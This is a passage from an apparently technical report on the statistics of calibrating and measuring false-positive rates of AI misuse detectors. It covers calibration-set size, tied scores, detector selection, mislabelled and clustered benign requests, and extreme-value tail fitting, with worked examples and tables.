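| 300,000 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 948 | 0.95 |

If the calibration set is too small, even its highest score is not a safe threshold. The minimum size is log δ / log(1 − α), which is 29,956 requests here but only 59 for the 5% target that Tong and colleagues use as an example. The method is still used, but usually for loose targets. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both α and δ to 10% by default. A developer with fewer than 29,956 requests needs a threshold above the largest observed score, and these methods offer no way to choose one.

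The minimum is the same as the number of requests needed to test a fixed threshold with no flags allowed, because the condition on k is equivalent to requiring that k − 1 flags in n requests give an upper confidence bound no higher than α. In a test, the threshold is fixed and the number of flags is random, whereas here the developer fixes the number of flags and lets the threshold vary. As long as they choose k before looking at the scores, they can use the same calibration set to set the threshold and to support a claim about it with 95% confidence. A separate test set is still useful because it can reveal a programming error or a calibration request that leaked into the training data.

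### What the extra confidence costs

At 100,000 requests, the high-confidence rule gives an average FPR of half the target. The threshold is therefore stricter than the target requires, and the detector misses some misuse it could have caught. How much it misses depends on how well it separates misuse from benign requests. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misuse scores follow the same distribution with a mean of 5. The detector then catches 90.0% of misuse at an FPR of one in ten thousand, 86.6% at half that rate and 84.4% at a third of it. Going from 30,000 calibration requests to a million would recover most of the lost detections.

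The choice of rule depends on what the developer has promised. A company that recalibrates its detectors every week and cares about total false flags over a year can reasonably use the rule that meets the target on average, since weeks above and below the target will partly cancel out. A company that publishes a maximum FPR for one detector should use the high-confidence rule.

### Target and realised rates in malware detection

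Malware researchers ran into these problems before developers of AI misuse detectors. Antivirus software scans huge numbers of harmless files, so it also needs an FPR of about one in ten thousand or less. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) found that every earlier malware study they knew of had either chosen its threshold on the test set or not said how it chose it. Choosing the threshold on the test set makes the FPR there match the target automatically, and the reported detection rate is then for a threshold that nobody could have known in advance.

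To measure the error this practice causes, they compared it with choosing the threshold on separate validation data, which serve as a calibration set. For some detectors, the detection rates differed by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grew as the FPR fell. The error was smallest for a neural network on a dataset of 2.5 million validation files and 4.2 million test files from the security company Sophos. When they kept the network and shrank the validation set, the errors grew, and the lowest FPRs became impossible to estimate.

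They also reported the realised FPR for each target. The figures below are for the Sophos data, where each detector averages the predictions of five models. The test set contains about 2.8 million benign files.

| Target FPR | Realised FPR, decision trees | Realised FPR, neural networks | Malware detected, decision trees | Malware detected, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18% | 0.87% | 80.6% | 97.8% |
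| 0.1% | 0.149% | 0.097% | 52.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.0089% | 23.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 80.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues aimed for 0.9 times each target rate as a safety margin. The neural networks came close to this for the first three targets. The decision trees exceeded the 0.1% target by half, producing about 4,200 false positives instead of the intended 2,550 or so. Sampling error cannot explain such a gap in datasets this large, so the validation and test files must have differed in some way. At the 0.01% target, the trees flagged less than half as many benign files as allowed. The last row is based on only 11 and 12 false positives.

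A strict threshold reduces detection much more for some detectors than for others. Tightening the target FPR from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the neural networks' detection rate by about four percentage points and the trees' by more than half. On a smaller dataset, a logistic regression model had a realised FPR of zero at both targets because its threshold was so high that it flagged nothing, including malware.

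They advise distrusting a detection rate at a given FPR if the size of the test set times that FPR is less than 100. For an FPR of one in ten thousand, that means a million benign requests, enough to measure the FPR to within about ±20%. A developer who only has to meet a target FPR needs far fewer, since the high-confidence rule works with 30,000.

### When the size of the dataset chooses the rate

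Some systems use the highest benign score as the threshold, regardless of how many benign scores they have. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined this practice in *Where the Numbers Come From*, an audit of provenance-based intrusion detection systems. These systems record how the programs, files and network connections on a computer interact, and score each item for signs of an attack. PIDSMaker, a software framework many of them share, flags any item that scores above the maximum from a validation period.

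This is the k = 1 rule, so its average FPR is 1/(n + 1), a rate set by the amount of validation data rather than by anyone's choice. With the same detector, a team that collects ten times as much validation data gets about a tenth of the false alarms and probably catches fewer attacks.

Moon and colleagues showed this effect on one trained model with 111,331 items in its validation set. They kept the model and its test scores fixed and recomputed the threshold from random subsets of 500 validation items. Across 100 such subsets, the median number of false positives was 464, compared with 2 for the full set. The middle half of the results ranged from 203 to 869.

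The Beta distribution predicts these numbers fairly well. The test data contain 281,585 items, almost all benign, so the full validation set should give about 2.5 false positives on average. Subsets of 500 should give a median of about 390, with the middle half between 162 and 780. The observed numbers are somewhat higher, but the theory explains most of the increase without assuming any change in the traffic. The experiment covers only one model, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it affects real systems.

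According to the audit, a threshold set from a short observation period may be too low for a longer one, because an item's score is its highest over the whole period. A misuse detector that takes the maximum score over tokens can have the same problem with long requests. One probe tested by Kramár and colleagues, with a threshold set from short prompts, flagged 1.1% of short benign prompts and 82% of very long ones. Calibration requests should therefore be as long as those the detector will screen in use.

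### Tied scores

The Beta distribution assumes that no two scores are equal, but detectors often produce ties. A language model asked to rate requests from 1 to 10 can give only ten different scores, and software may round a probability of 0.99998 to 1.00.

Suppose 40 of 100,000 calibration requests share the maximum possible score of 1.00. Under the high-confidence rule, the threshold is the fifth-largest score, which is also 1.00. If the detector flags only requests that score above the threshold, it flags nothing and catches no misuse. If it flags requests at or above the threshold, it flags all 40, a false-positive rate of 4 in 10,000, and no other threshold gives a rate between zero and that.

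The proof by Tong and colleagues shows that the strict version is always safe: with ties, the chance of exceeding the target can only be lower than the formula says. The "at or above" version has no such guarantee. The p-values in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, build in the same caution. The p-value of a new request is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1),

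so a tie counts in the request's favour. If the detector flags requests with a p-value of at most α, the average FPR is at most α, with or without ties. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which means that a detector with fewer than 9,999 calibration requests can never flag anything at a target of one in ten thousand.

The best remedy is usually to avoid ties. A developer can store the detector's raw output before any rounding, or use a second score to order requests that tie on the first. Breaking ties at random also restores the exact Beta distribution, but the system might then refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Ties can have a large effect. For one detector in the intrusion-detection audit, the average number of alerts an analyst would have to read before finding every attack ranged from 24 to 46,639, depending only on how tied items were ordered.

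### Choosing among many detectors

Developers usually try several detector designs and train each one several times from different random starting points, called seeds. If they choose the best detector using the same benign requests they used to set the threshold, its realised FPR will tend to be higher than the calculations above imply.

Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good probes, sets each threshold at the highest of 10,000 benign scores, and keeps the probe that catches the most misuse. Since the probes are equally good, the chosen probe is likely to be one whose threshold was low by chance, which also causes more false positives. If the probes' errors were independent and the developer always chose the probe with the lowest threshold relative to its benign traffic, the chosen probe's average realised FPR would be 5.2 in ten thousand instead of one in ten thousand. The high-confidence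 rule also fails under the same assumptions. With 100,000 requests and k = 5, each probe has a 2.9% chance of exceeding the target, but the chosen probe would exceed it 95% of the time.

These figures are a worst case. Probes that differ only in their seeds give similar scores to the same requests, so their chance errors are mostly shared. Choosing among them therefore does less harm, though the developer can't easily tell how much less.

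Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data, which they also used to set the threshold. They reported results on separate test prompts, so this choice did not bias the reported rates. Choosing a seed this way brought a small benefit. Compared with the median seed, the chosen one reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median design, while switching from the simplest probe design to the best one reduced it by 0.039. The chosen seed was often not the one that did best on the test prompts.

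Using the test set itself to choose a model or threshold is worse. Moon and colleagues found that four of the nine intrusion detectors they inspected did this using the test data's attack labels. For two of these detectors, on two computers each, they compared the version of each model that scored best on the test set with the version at the end of training. The selected versions scored 0.16 to 0.33 higher on a 0-to-1 measure of detection. Choosing each model's version by how the other 39 models performed removed nearly all of this advantage, so most of it came from picking a point in training where that particular model happened to score well.

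One straightforward way to protect the threshold is to choose the detector on one set of benign requests and set the threshold on another. A second is to divide the accepted risk, δ, by the number of candidate detectors, which is valid however strongly the detectors' errors are correlated. With 100 candidates, δ falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the minimum calibration set grows from about 30,000 requests to 76,000.

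For a developer with 100,000 benign requests and 100 candidates, splitting the data is better. Half the requests can be used to choose the detector, and setting the threshold on the other 50,000 allows k = 2, with an average realised FPR of 0.4 in ten thousand. Using all 100,000 for both purposes with the smaller δ also gives k = 2, but the average FPR is only 0.2 in ten thousand, so the detector misses more misuse than necessary. With only two or three candidates, dividing δ reduces detection much less and can be the better choice.

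The calibration set has to stay separate from the training data even after the threshold is set. If the developer finds false positives in the calibration set and retrains the detector on them, those requests will get lower scores than similar new ones, and the next threshold will be too low. The developer then needs fresh calibration requests. Averaging detectors trained with different seeds avoids having to choose one seed, and it can also improve detection. At a realised FPR of one in 100,000, Nguyen and colleagues raised malware detection from an expected 69% with earlier methods to 80% with their best type of model, which averaged five networks that differed only in their seeds.

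## Are the benign requests really benign, and really independent?

The calculations so far assume that every request in a benign set is harmless and that the requests are independent. At a target false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, 20 harmful requests hidden among 100,000 can make a detector miss half the misuse it would otherwise catch. If requests from the same user are similar, 100,000 requests from 5,000 users may carry only as much information as 20,800 independent ones.

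### Harmful requests left in the set

A good detector gives misuse high scores, so any misuse left in a benign set tends to be among the top scores, which determine the threshold. Suppose 20 of 100,000 calibration requests are harmful and have the 20 highest scores. A developer aiming for an FPR of one in ten thousand sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which belongs to a harmful request. Every benign request in the set scores lower, so the realised FPR is probably less than a tenth of the target. But the detector will miss about half of any new misuse resembling those 20 requests. With a threshold set on the benign requests alone, it would have caught nearly all of that misuse.

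In a test set, the same labelling error makes the detector look worse than it is. If the detector flags the 20 harmful requests and nothing else, the developer counts them as 20 false positives. The measured rate is 2 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.1 in 10,000, so the developer wrongly concludes that the detector has missed its target.

The benign set contains some misuse, so the measured false-positive rate (FPR) counts flags on harmful requests as well as benign ones. The harmful requests add about c × D to the measured FPR, where c is their share of the set and D is the share of them that score above the threshold. If a developer chooses the threshold so that the measured FPR equals the target, the realised FPR is roughly the target minus c × D. The table assumes that every harmful request scores higher than every benign one and that the detector under test flags all the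 harmful requests. Rates are per 10,000 requests.

| Harmful requests among 100,000 | Average realised FPR with the threshold at the tenth-largest score | Measured rate if the true FPR is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | below 0.1 | 3.0 |

The contamination therefore has to be well below the target rate. At a target of 0.01%, one harmful request in 100,000 causes an error of about 10%, which is tolerable. At a target of 1%, it would take one in 1,000 to cause the same error.

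Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a version of this result for conformal methods. It holds when harmful items tend to score higher than benign ones. If they scored lower, contamination could raise the FPR instead, but the paper treats this as uncommon. Its experiments on six image datasets, in which the "harmful" items were pictures from a different source, compared three ways of handling a contaminated calibration set at a target FPR of 1%:

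| Contamination | Realised FPR, set left as it was | Realised FPR, top scores deleted unread | Realised FPR, top 50 labelled and outliers removed | Detection after labelling, relative to the set left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times |

With a clean set, detection would have been 1.17, 1.55 and 1.96 times as high as with the contaminated one. For a target false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, the corresponding contamination levels are only 1, 3 and 5 in 10,000. Labelling 50 items recovered most of the lost detection. Deleting the top-scoring items without reading them is the worst choice, because it also removes the benign items that are hardest for the detector.

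### Relabelling the top scores

Bashari and colleagues prove a guarantee for their labelling method that holds only if the number of labels is at most the target FPR times n + 1, which is ten labels for 100,000 requests. In the example with 20 harmful requests, ten labels would remove ten of them and leave the other ten to set the threshold. The developer can do better by labelling requests from the highest score down until ten benign ones have been found. This takes 30 labels and gives the tenth-largest benign score, the same threshold as a fully cleaned set. Harmful requests further down the ranking matter only because they slightly reduce the number of benign ones.

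Reading only the flagged requests in a test set is riskier. Suppose the detector flags 30 of 100,000 requests labelled benign, and a reviewer finds that 20 of the 30 are harmful. The corrected FPR of 1 in 10,000 is about right for this set, since any harmful requests among the unflagged ones barely change the denominator. But if the detector missed another 50 harmful requests, it caught only 29% of the misuse, though from the review it appears to have caught all of it. The FPR can also be wrong if someone cleaned the set beforehand. If an earlier filter removed ten harmless security questions as harmful, and the detector would flag them too, the true FPR is 2 in 10,000. Nobody rereads those questions, because the filter and the detector both classify them as harmful.

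Medical researchers use the term discrepant resolution for rechecking only the cases where a test and the original label disagree. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, knows of no valid way to estimate a test's error rates from these rechecks alone. It wants at least some of the agreeing cases rechecked as well.

*CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a language-model safety classifier, used the one-sided approach. Three reviewers examined content that the classifier flagged but the benchmark labeled safe, and changed the label if they all agreed with the classifier's reasoning. The paper reports that they changed 14.67% of labels in the BeaverTails dataset and 14.44% in ToxicChat. Such a review can only turn false positives into correct detections, and reviewers who have read the classifier's reasoning may be inclined to accept it. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark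 of AI agents' actions, five reviewers checked every case. They changed only five verdicts, including four from unsafe to safe that a review of flagged "safe" cases alone would have missed.

### How clean are public datasets?

Public chat logs are a convenient source of benign requests, but they also contain a lot of unwanted content. *WildChat*, a collection by Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), has about a million conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of the users' messages as toxic, and both flagged 3.73%. Manual checks suggested that most messages flagged by only one filter were toxic. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a filter flagged about 5% of the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, and they expected the real share to be higher because the filter missed many harmful messages. *ShareChat* (2025) reports toxic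 user messages in 3% to 4% of conversations on the search assistant Perplexity and 11% to 13% on the chatbot Grok.

Most of this does not contaminate the benign data for a detector of weapons or hacking requests. One of the *WildChat* filters put 88.5% of the messages it flagged in its sexual category. The categories in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, so removing the flagged conversations could leave malware requests in the data. The share of such requests in either dataset is unknown. It may be higher than in ordinary traffic, at least in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Many of that dataset's users came to compare models and, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), often opened with adversarial prompts.

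Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of *WildChat*. If 2 in 10,000 of those conversations were real attempts to get help with weapons, and a classifier flagged them all, its FPR would be about 0.08%, close enough to 0.1% for most purposes. At a target of 0.01%, the classifier would flag only 1 in 10,000 conversations, half the number of real attempts.

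Datasets built for testing detectors also contain mislabelled requests. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) read eight randomly chosen false positives out of the 143 from their own test of a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. One record labelled benign asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, so the detector was right to flag it. Eight records are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but the test had only 1,521 benign records, so even one mislabelled record is a contamination rate of 6.6 in 10,000.

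### Requests on which careful people disagree

Another of the eight records was a request for sexually explicit fiction. As with penetration testing, whether flagging it is a false positive depends entirely on the policy.

Disputed requests can affect the measured FPR as much as sampling error does. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 100,000 requests, and reviewers agree that ten are benign and eight are harmful but split on the other twelve. The FPR is 1.0 in 10,000 if the disputed requests count as harmful and 2.2 in 10,000 if they count as benign. A set ten times larger would narrow the confidence interval around each figure but leave the gap between them. For inconclusive test results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. A developer can do the same with disputed labels, provided that the reviewers judge each request without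 seeing the detector's score.

A written policy can resolve many of these disputes, but policies will differ between services. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier trained on examples generated from a detailed policy. The policy allows few harmless exceptions for chemical and biological weapons, while its treatment of hate speech and requests for support with self-harm depends heavily on context. According to the paper, a consumer chatbot and a research service would apply different thresholds to the same scores. An FPR measured under one policy may therefore be wrong for another, even with identical traffic.

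What counts as a flag can be just as unclear. The system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its FPR was 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only blocks did.

### Requests that come in groups

False flags probably cluster on particular users, such as toxicologists, and on requests that come from a single application or share a template. In the prompt-injection audit, one component flagged all 747 benign records that shared a fixed introductory text, but only 54 of the 774 without it.

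Chat logs contain many groups of related requests. *WildChat* has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, about five per address, and 211 users submitted one copied jailbreak prompt a total of 3,903 times. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of prompts that share a template and suspect that scripts submitted them in bulk.

Whether this grouping matters depends on how the developer drew the sample. If they picked 100,000 requests individually at random from a day's 100 million, the requests are practically independent draws from that day's traffic, and the binomial intervals hold for that day. If they recruited 5,000 users and kept everything those users sent, or if they want to predict the rate for next month's users, they have to allow for the grouping. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the general result that correlation within groups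 does not by itself require an adjustment.

The standard adjustment is the design effect, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each user contributes m requests and ρ is the correlation between flags on two requests from the same user, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent requests by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by this factor. When flags are rare, ρ is close to the chance that the detector flags another request from the same user, given that it has flagged one. With 20 requests per user and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A sample of 100,000 requests then has an effective size of about 20,800, and the upper bound when there are no flags rises from 0.3 to 1.4 in 10,000.

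| Requests per user | ρ | Design effect | Effective size of 100,000 requests | 95% upper bound with no flags, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 55,600 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 51,300 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 20,800 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 9,500 | 3.15 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 4,800 | 6.23 |

Collecting more requests from the same users soon stops helping, because at ρ = 0.2 one user's requests can never count for more than five independent ones. An effective size of 20,800 is also too small to set a threshold with 95% confidence, which requires 29,956 independent requests, so even the highest of the 100,000 scores may be too low.

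The formula assumes that all users send the same number of requests. If they don't, m should be the average group size weighted by requests, which can be far larger than the average per user. For example, if one application sends 10,000 requests and 90,000 people send one each, the average per user is 1.1, but the average weighted by requests is about 1,000. At ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size of these 100,000 requests is below 500.

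### Estimating the design effect

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models. These estimate the effect of grouping directly from the results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of 9.3. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures describe correct answers, so they show how much grouping can matter but do not give ρ for false flags.

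For rare flags, Miller's formula reduces to something a developer can work out by hand. If kᵤ is the number of flags on user u's requests, the estimated design effect is about

Σ kᵤ² / Σ kᵤ.

Ten flags from ten users give a design effect of 1. If the ten come from four users, with five, three, one and one flags, the design effect is (25 + 9 + 1 + 1)/10 = 3.6. The developer can then divide both the flags and the requests by 3.6 and compute the exact interval from those smaller numbers. For ten flags in 100,000 requests, the interval widens from 0.48–1.84 to about 0.2–3.0 per 10,000 requests.

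Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed this kind of adjustment for health surveys. In their simulations, the adjusted intervals covered the true rate better than intervals based on the normal distribution. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend a similar correction to Wilson's interval for face recognition, where one photograph appears in many comparisons. One could instead fit a model with a separate effect for each group, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model usually assumes equally strong correlation in every group. That assumption is doubtful for users, since some send near-copies of one request and others ask about many different topics.

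The estimated design effect is uncertain. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. For false flags, even thousands of users may not be enough, because nearly all the information comes from the handful who had a request flagged.

### One request per user, or whole users resampled

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen request from each user. If a detector flagged nothing in a sample of one conversation from each of *WildChat*'s 204,736 IP addresses, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0.15 in 10,000. Different users can still send copies of the same prompt, so the developer should also group near-identical texts. IP addresses identify users imperfectly, since some users' addresses changed even during a conversation.

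Keeping one request per user also means the developer measures the average FPR over users, not over requests. Suppose 99% of users send one request each, with an FPR of 0.5 in 10,000, and the other 1% send 100 each, with an FPR of 4 in 10,000. The average over users is about 0.5 in 10,000, but the average over requests is 2.3 in 10,000. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) shows a similar effect in published data. A detector called TS-Guard had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms) of 0.902 when each record counted equally, but 0.719 when each interaction did. To estimate the rate per request from a sample with one request per user, the developer has to weight each request by the number its user sent, which makes the estimate noisier.

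Resampling whole users, a form of the bootstrap, keeps all the data. The developer draws users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, includes all of each drawn user's requests, and recalculates the FPR. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did this with groups of related texts, after finding that their 5,000 records formed at most 1,286 independent groups. For a detector with an FPR of 6.05%, the interval widened from 4.96–7.36% to 4.0–8.2%. That implies a design effect of about 3, meaning the 1,521 benign records gave about as much information as 500 independent ones.

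The method gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few flags. If the original set has none, every resample has none, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. With one flagged user, the upper end is only about three times the measured rate, because a resample rarely includes that user more than three times, while the exact interval for a single flag extends to 5.6 times the measured rate. Clustered standard errors also give an interval from 0 to 0 when there are no flags. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow for small sets of grouped questions. The paper recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate.

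Such a model still needs information about ρ, and a set without flags provides almost none. Even if ρ is known, the bound depends on how flags are distributed across users. With no flags from 5,000 users who sent 20 requests each, the bound of 1.4 in 10,000 at ρ = 0.2 covers the worst case, in which every affected user gets the same number of flags. If users' false-positive rates follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is 0.8 in 10,000. A developer can estimate ρ by lowering the threshold until the detector flags, for example, 1% of requests, and counting how many flags fall on the same users. This estimate is reasonable only if false flags are about as concentrated at the real threshold, and they could well be more concentrated there if the highest benign scores come from a few specialists.

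## How does extreme value theory extend the tail beyond the data?

With 20,000 benign requests, the strictest threshold available from ranking the scores is the highest score, which has only an 86% chance of meeting a target of one in ten thousand. For a better chance, the developer has to set the threshold above every score in the set, which requires an assumption about how quickly benign scores become rarer as they rise. Extreme value theory supplies the assumption that, above a high enough level, most continuous scores follow one of a small family of curves. The developer can fit one of these curves to the top 200 scores and extend it. The result depends heavily on the curve's shape. In the example below, shapes that fit the 200 scores almost equally well would give realised FPRs from 0.2 to 2.3 in ten thousand at the same threshold.

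### The theorem

Choose a level u, ignore every score below it, and call the amount by which a score S exceeds u its excess. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, describes the excesses as u rises towards the highest possible score. For a wide class of distributions, there is a positive scale σ, which depends on u, such that

P((S − u)/σ > y | S > u) → (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ) for every y > 0.

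In words, the rescaled excesses approach one curve with a single shape parameter, ξ, whatever the scores below u look like. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y). When ξ is negative, it is zero for any y beyond −1/ξ. For a high but finite u, the excesses therefore roughly follow the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The theorem's condition concerns how the threshold has to rise as the FPR falls. Let b(t) be the score that one benign request in t exceeds. As t grows, there must be a positive function a(t) for which

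[b(ty) − b(t)]/a(t) → (y^ξ − 1)/ξ,

or ln y when ξ = 0. Setting y to 10 gives the rise in the threshold for a tenfold cut in the FPR. Far enough into the tail, each such rise has to be about 10^ξ times the one before, so the sign of ξ separates three types of tail.

| ξ | Tail | Rise in the threshold for each further tenfold cut in the FPR | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Ends at a highest possible score, u − σ/ξ | Shrinks | Uniform, beta |
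| 0 | Falls off exponentially | Stays the same | Exponential, logistic, normal |
| Above 0 | Heavy, like a power law | Grows | Pareto, Student's t |

Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, writes that the condition "holds for all common continuous distribution functions". It is harder to determine how high the threshold u has to be, which the theorem does not specify. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, point out that for normally distributed scores, ξ approaches its limit of 0 so slowly that a fit to real data gives a negative value. Their formula for the local shape gives −0.13 at the top 1% of a normal distribution and −0.06 at the top 0.01%. For a log-normal distribution (the exponential of a standard normal), the limit is also 0, but the local shape at the top 1% is +0.25.

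The theorem also controls only the absolute gap between the true curve and the GPD. If 1% of benign requests exceed u, a target FPR of one in ten thousand means that 1% of those requests exceed the threshold. An absolute error of 0.01 in the curve could then double the FPR, yet it would be hard to see on a plot. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) applies the theorem to the opposite problem of almost never missing a positive. Its guarantee requires assuming that the gap shrinks faster than the theorem requires. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen note that log-normal scores violate this assumption and call their analysis "an optimistic scenario".

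### Peaks over threshold, step by step

Peaks over threshold turns the theorem into an estimate. (The threshold in the name is the level u, which is lower than the detector's threshold.) The developer first picks u, for example the score that 1% of the n benign requests exceed, and counts the N_u scores above it. Next, they subtract u from each of those scores and fit a GPD to the excesses, which gives estimates of σ and ξ. Finally, they multiply the share of requests above u by the GPD's estimate of how many of those go further:

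P(S > x) = (N_u/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The first factor comes from counting, and only the second relies on the theorem. Setting the product equal to a target FPR of α and solving for x gives the threshold:

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(N_u/(nα))^ξ − 1], or x = u + σ × ln(N_u/(nα)) when ξ = 0.

Other fields already set alarm thresholds this way. The closest parallel is in medicine, where *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) applies extreme value theory to new antibody tests, which have few samples of known disease status. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits a GPD to calibration scores to reach error rates that the usual conformal methods cannot. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula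 to set a monthly alarm threshold for satellites. It models the top 2% of scores, or uses ranking instead when there are fewer than 30 excesses. The target α is 1%, so the curve extends only from the top 2% to the top 1%. Even so, the paper says α is "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

### A worked example

Suppose 200 of 20,000 benign requests score above u, the fitted scale is σ = 0.8, and the target false-positive rate is one in 10,000. The target is 200/(20,000 × 0.0001) = 100 times lower than the rate at u. If ξ = 0, each tenfold cut in the rate raises the threshold by 0.8 × ln 10 = 1.84, so two tenfold cuts raise it to u + 3.68. If ξ = 0.1, the first cut raises it by 2.07 and the second by 2.61, to u + 4.68. If ξ = −0.1, the second increase is smaller than the first, the threshold is u + 2.95, and the fitted distribution has no benign scores above u + 8.

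The table shows the FPR, in false positives per 10,000 requests, when the developer assumes one value of ξ but another is true, with σ = 0.8 throughout.

| ξ assumed | Threshold | Realised FPR if ξ is −0.1 | Realised FPR if ξ is 0 | Realised FPR if ξ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | u + 2.95 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 0 | u + 3.68 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | u + 4.68 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A developer who assumes ξ = 0 when it is really 0.1 gets 2.3 times as many false positives as intended. Assuming ξ = 0.1 when it is really 0 sets the threshold a full point too high, so the detector catches less misuse.

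These errors are somewhat exaggerated, because the developer estimates σ and ξ together from the same excesses, and a larger estimate of σ partly makes up for an estimate of ξ that is too small. If the true values are σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.1, the average excess is σ/(1 − ξ) = 0.89. A developer who fixes ξ at 0 would therefore estimate σ as 0.89 and set the threshold at u + 4.09, and the realised FPR would be 1.6 in 10,000.

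### Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ under which the observed excesses y₁, y₂, … would have been most probable. That means maximising

−N_u × ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

With many excesses and ξ above −0.5, the estimate of ξ is approximately normal with a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√N_u. For 200 excesses, the standard error is 0.07 if ξ = 0 and 0.08 if ξ = 0.1, so the values of ξ in neighbouring rows of the table are little more than one standard error apart. If ξ were 0.1, a test at the 5% level would reject ξ = 0 only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 785 excesses, or 78,500 benign requests if u stays at the top 1%.

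The estimates of σ and ξ have a correlation of about −0.7 when ξ is near 0, so an interval for the threshold has to account for that correlation. In the example, the threshold's standard error is 0.43, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 0.70.

A profile-likelihood interval works better here than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, because a heavier tail raises the threshold by more than a lighter tail lowers it. For each candidate threshold, the developer finds the best-fitting σ and ξ among the pairs that imply it, and keeps the candidate if their log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. If the 200 excesses matched an exponential curve with σ = 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about u + 3.1 to u + 5.0.

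A cautious developer can set the threshold at the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, which in this example is about u + 4.7, where the estimated FPR is 0.29 in 10,000. This is slightly stricter than using the highest of 30,000 scores as the threshold, which gives an average realised FPR of 0.33 in 10,000. Peaks over threshold can give a 95% limit from 20,000 requests, which ranking alone could not, but the limit is valid only if the tail follows a GPD.

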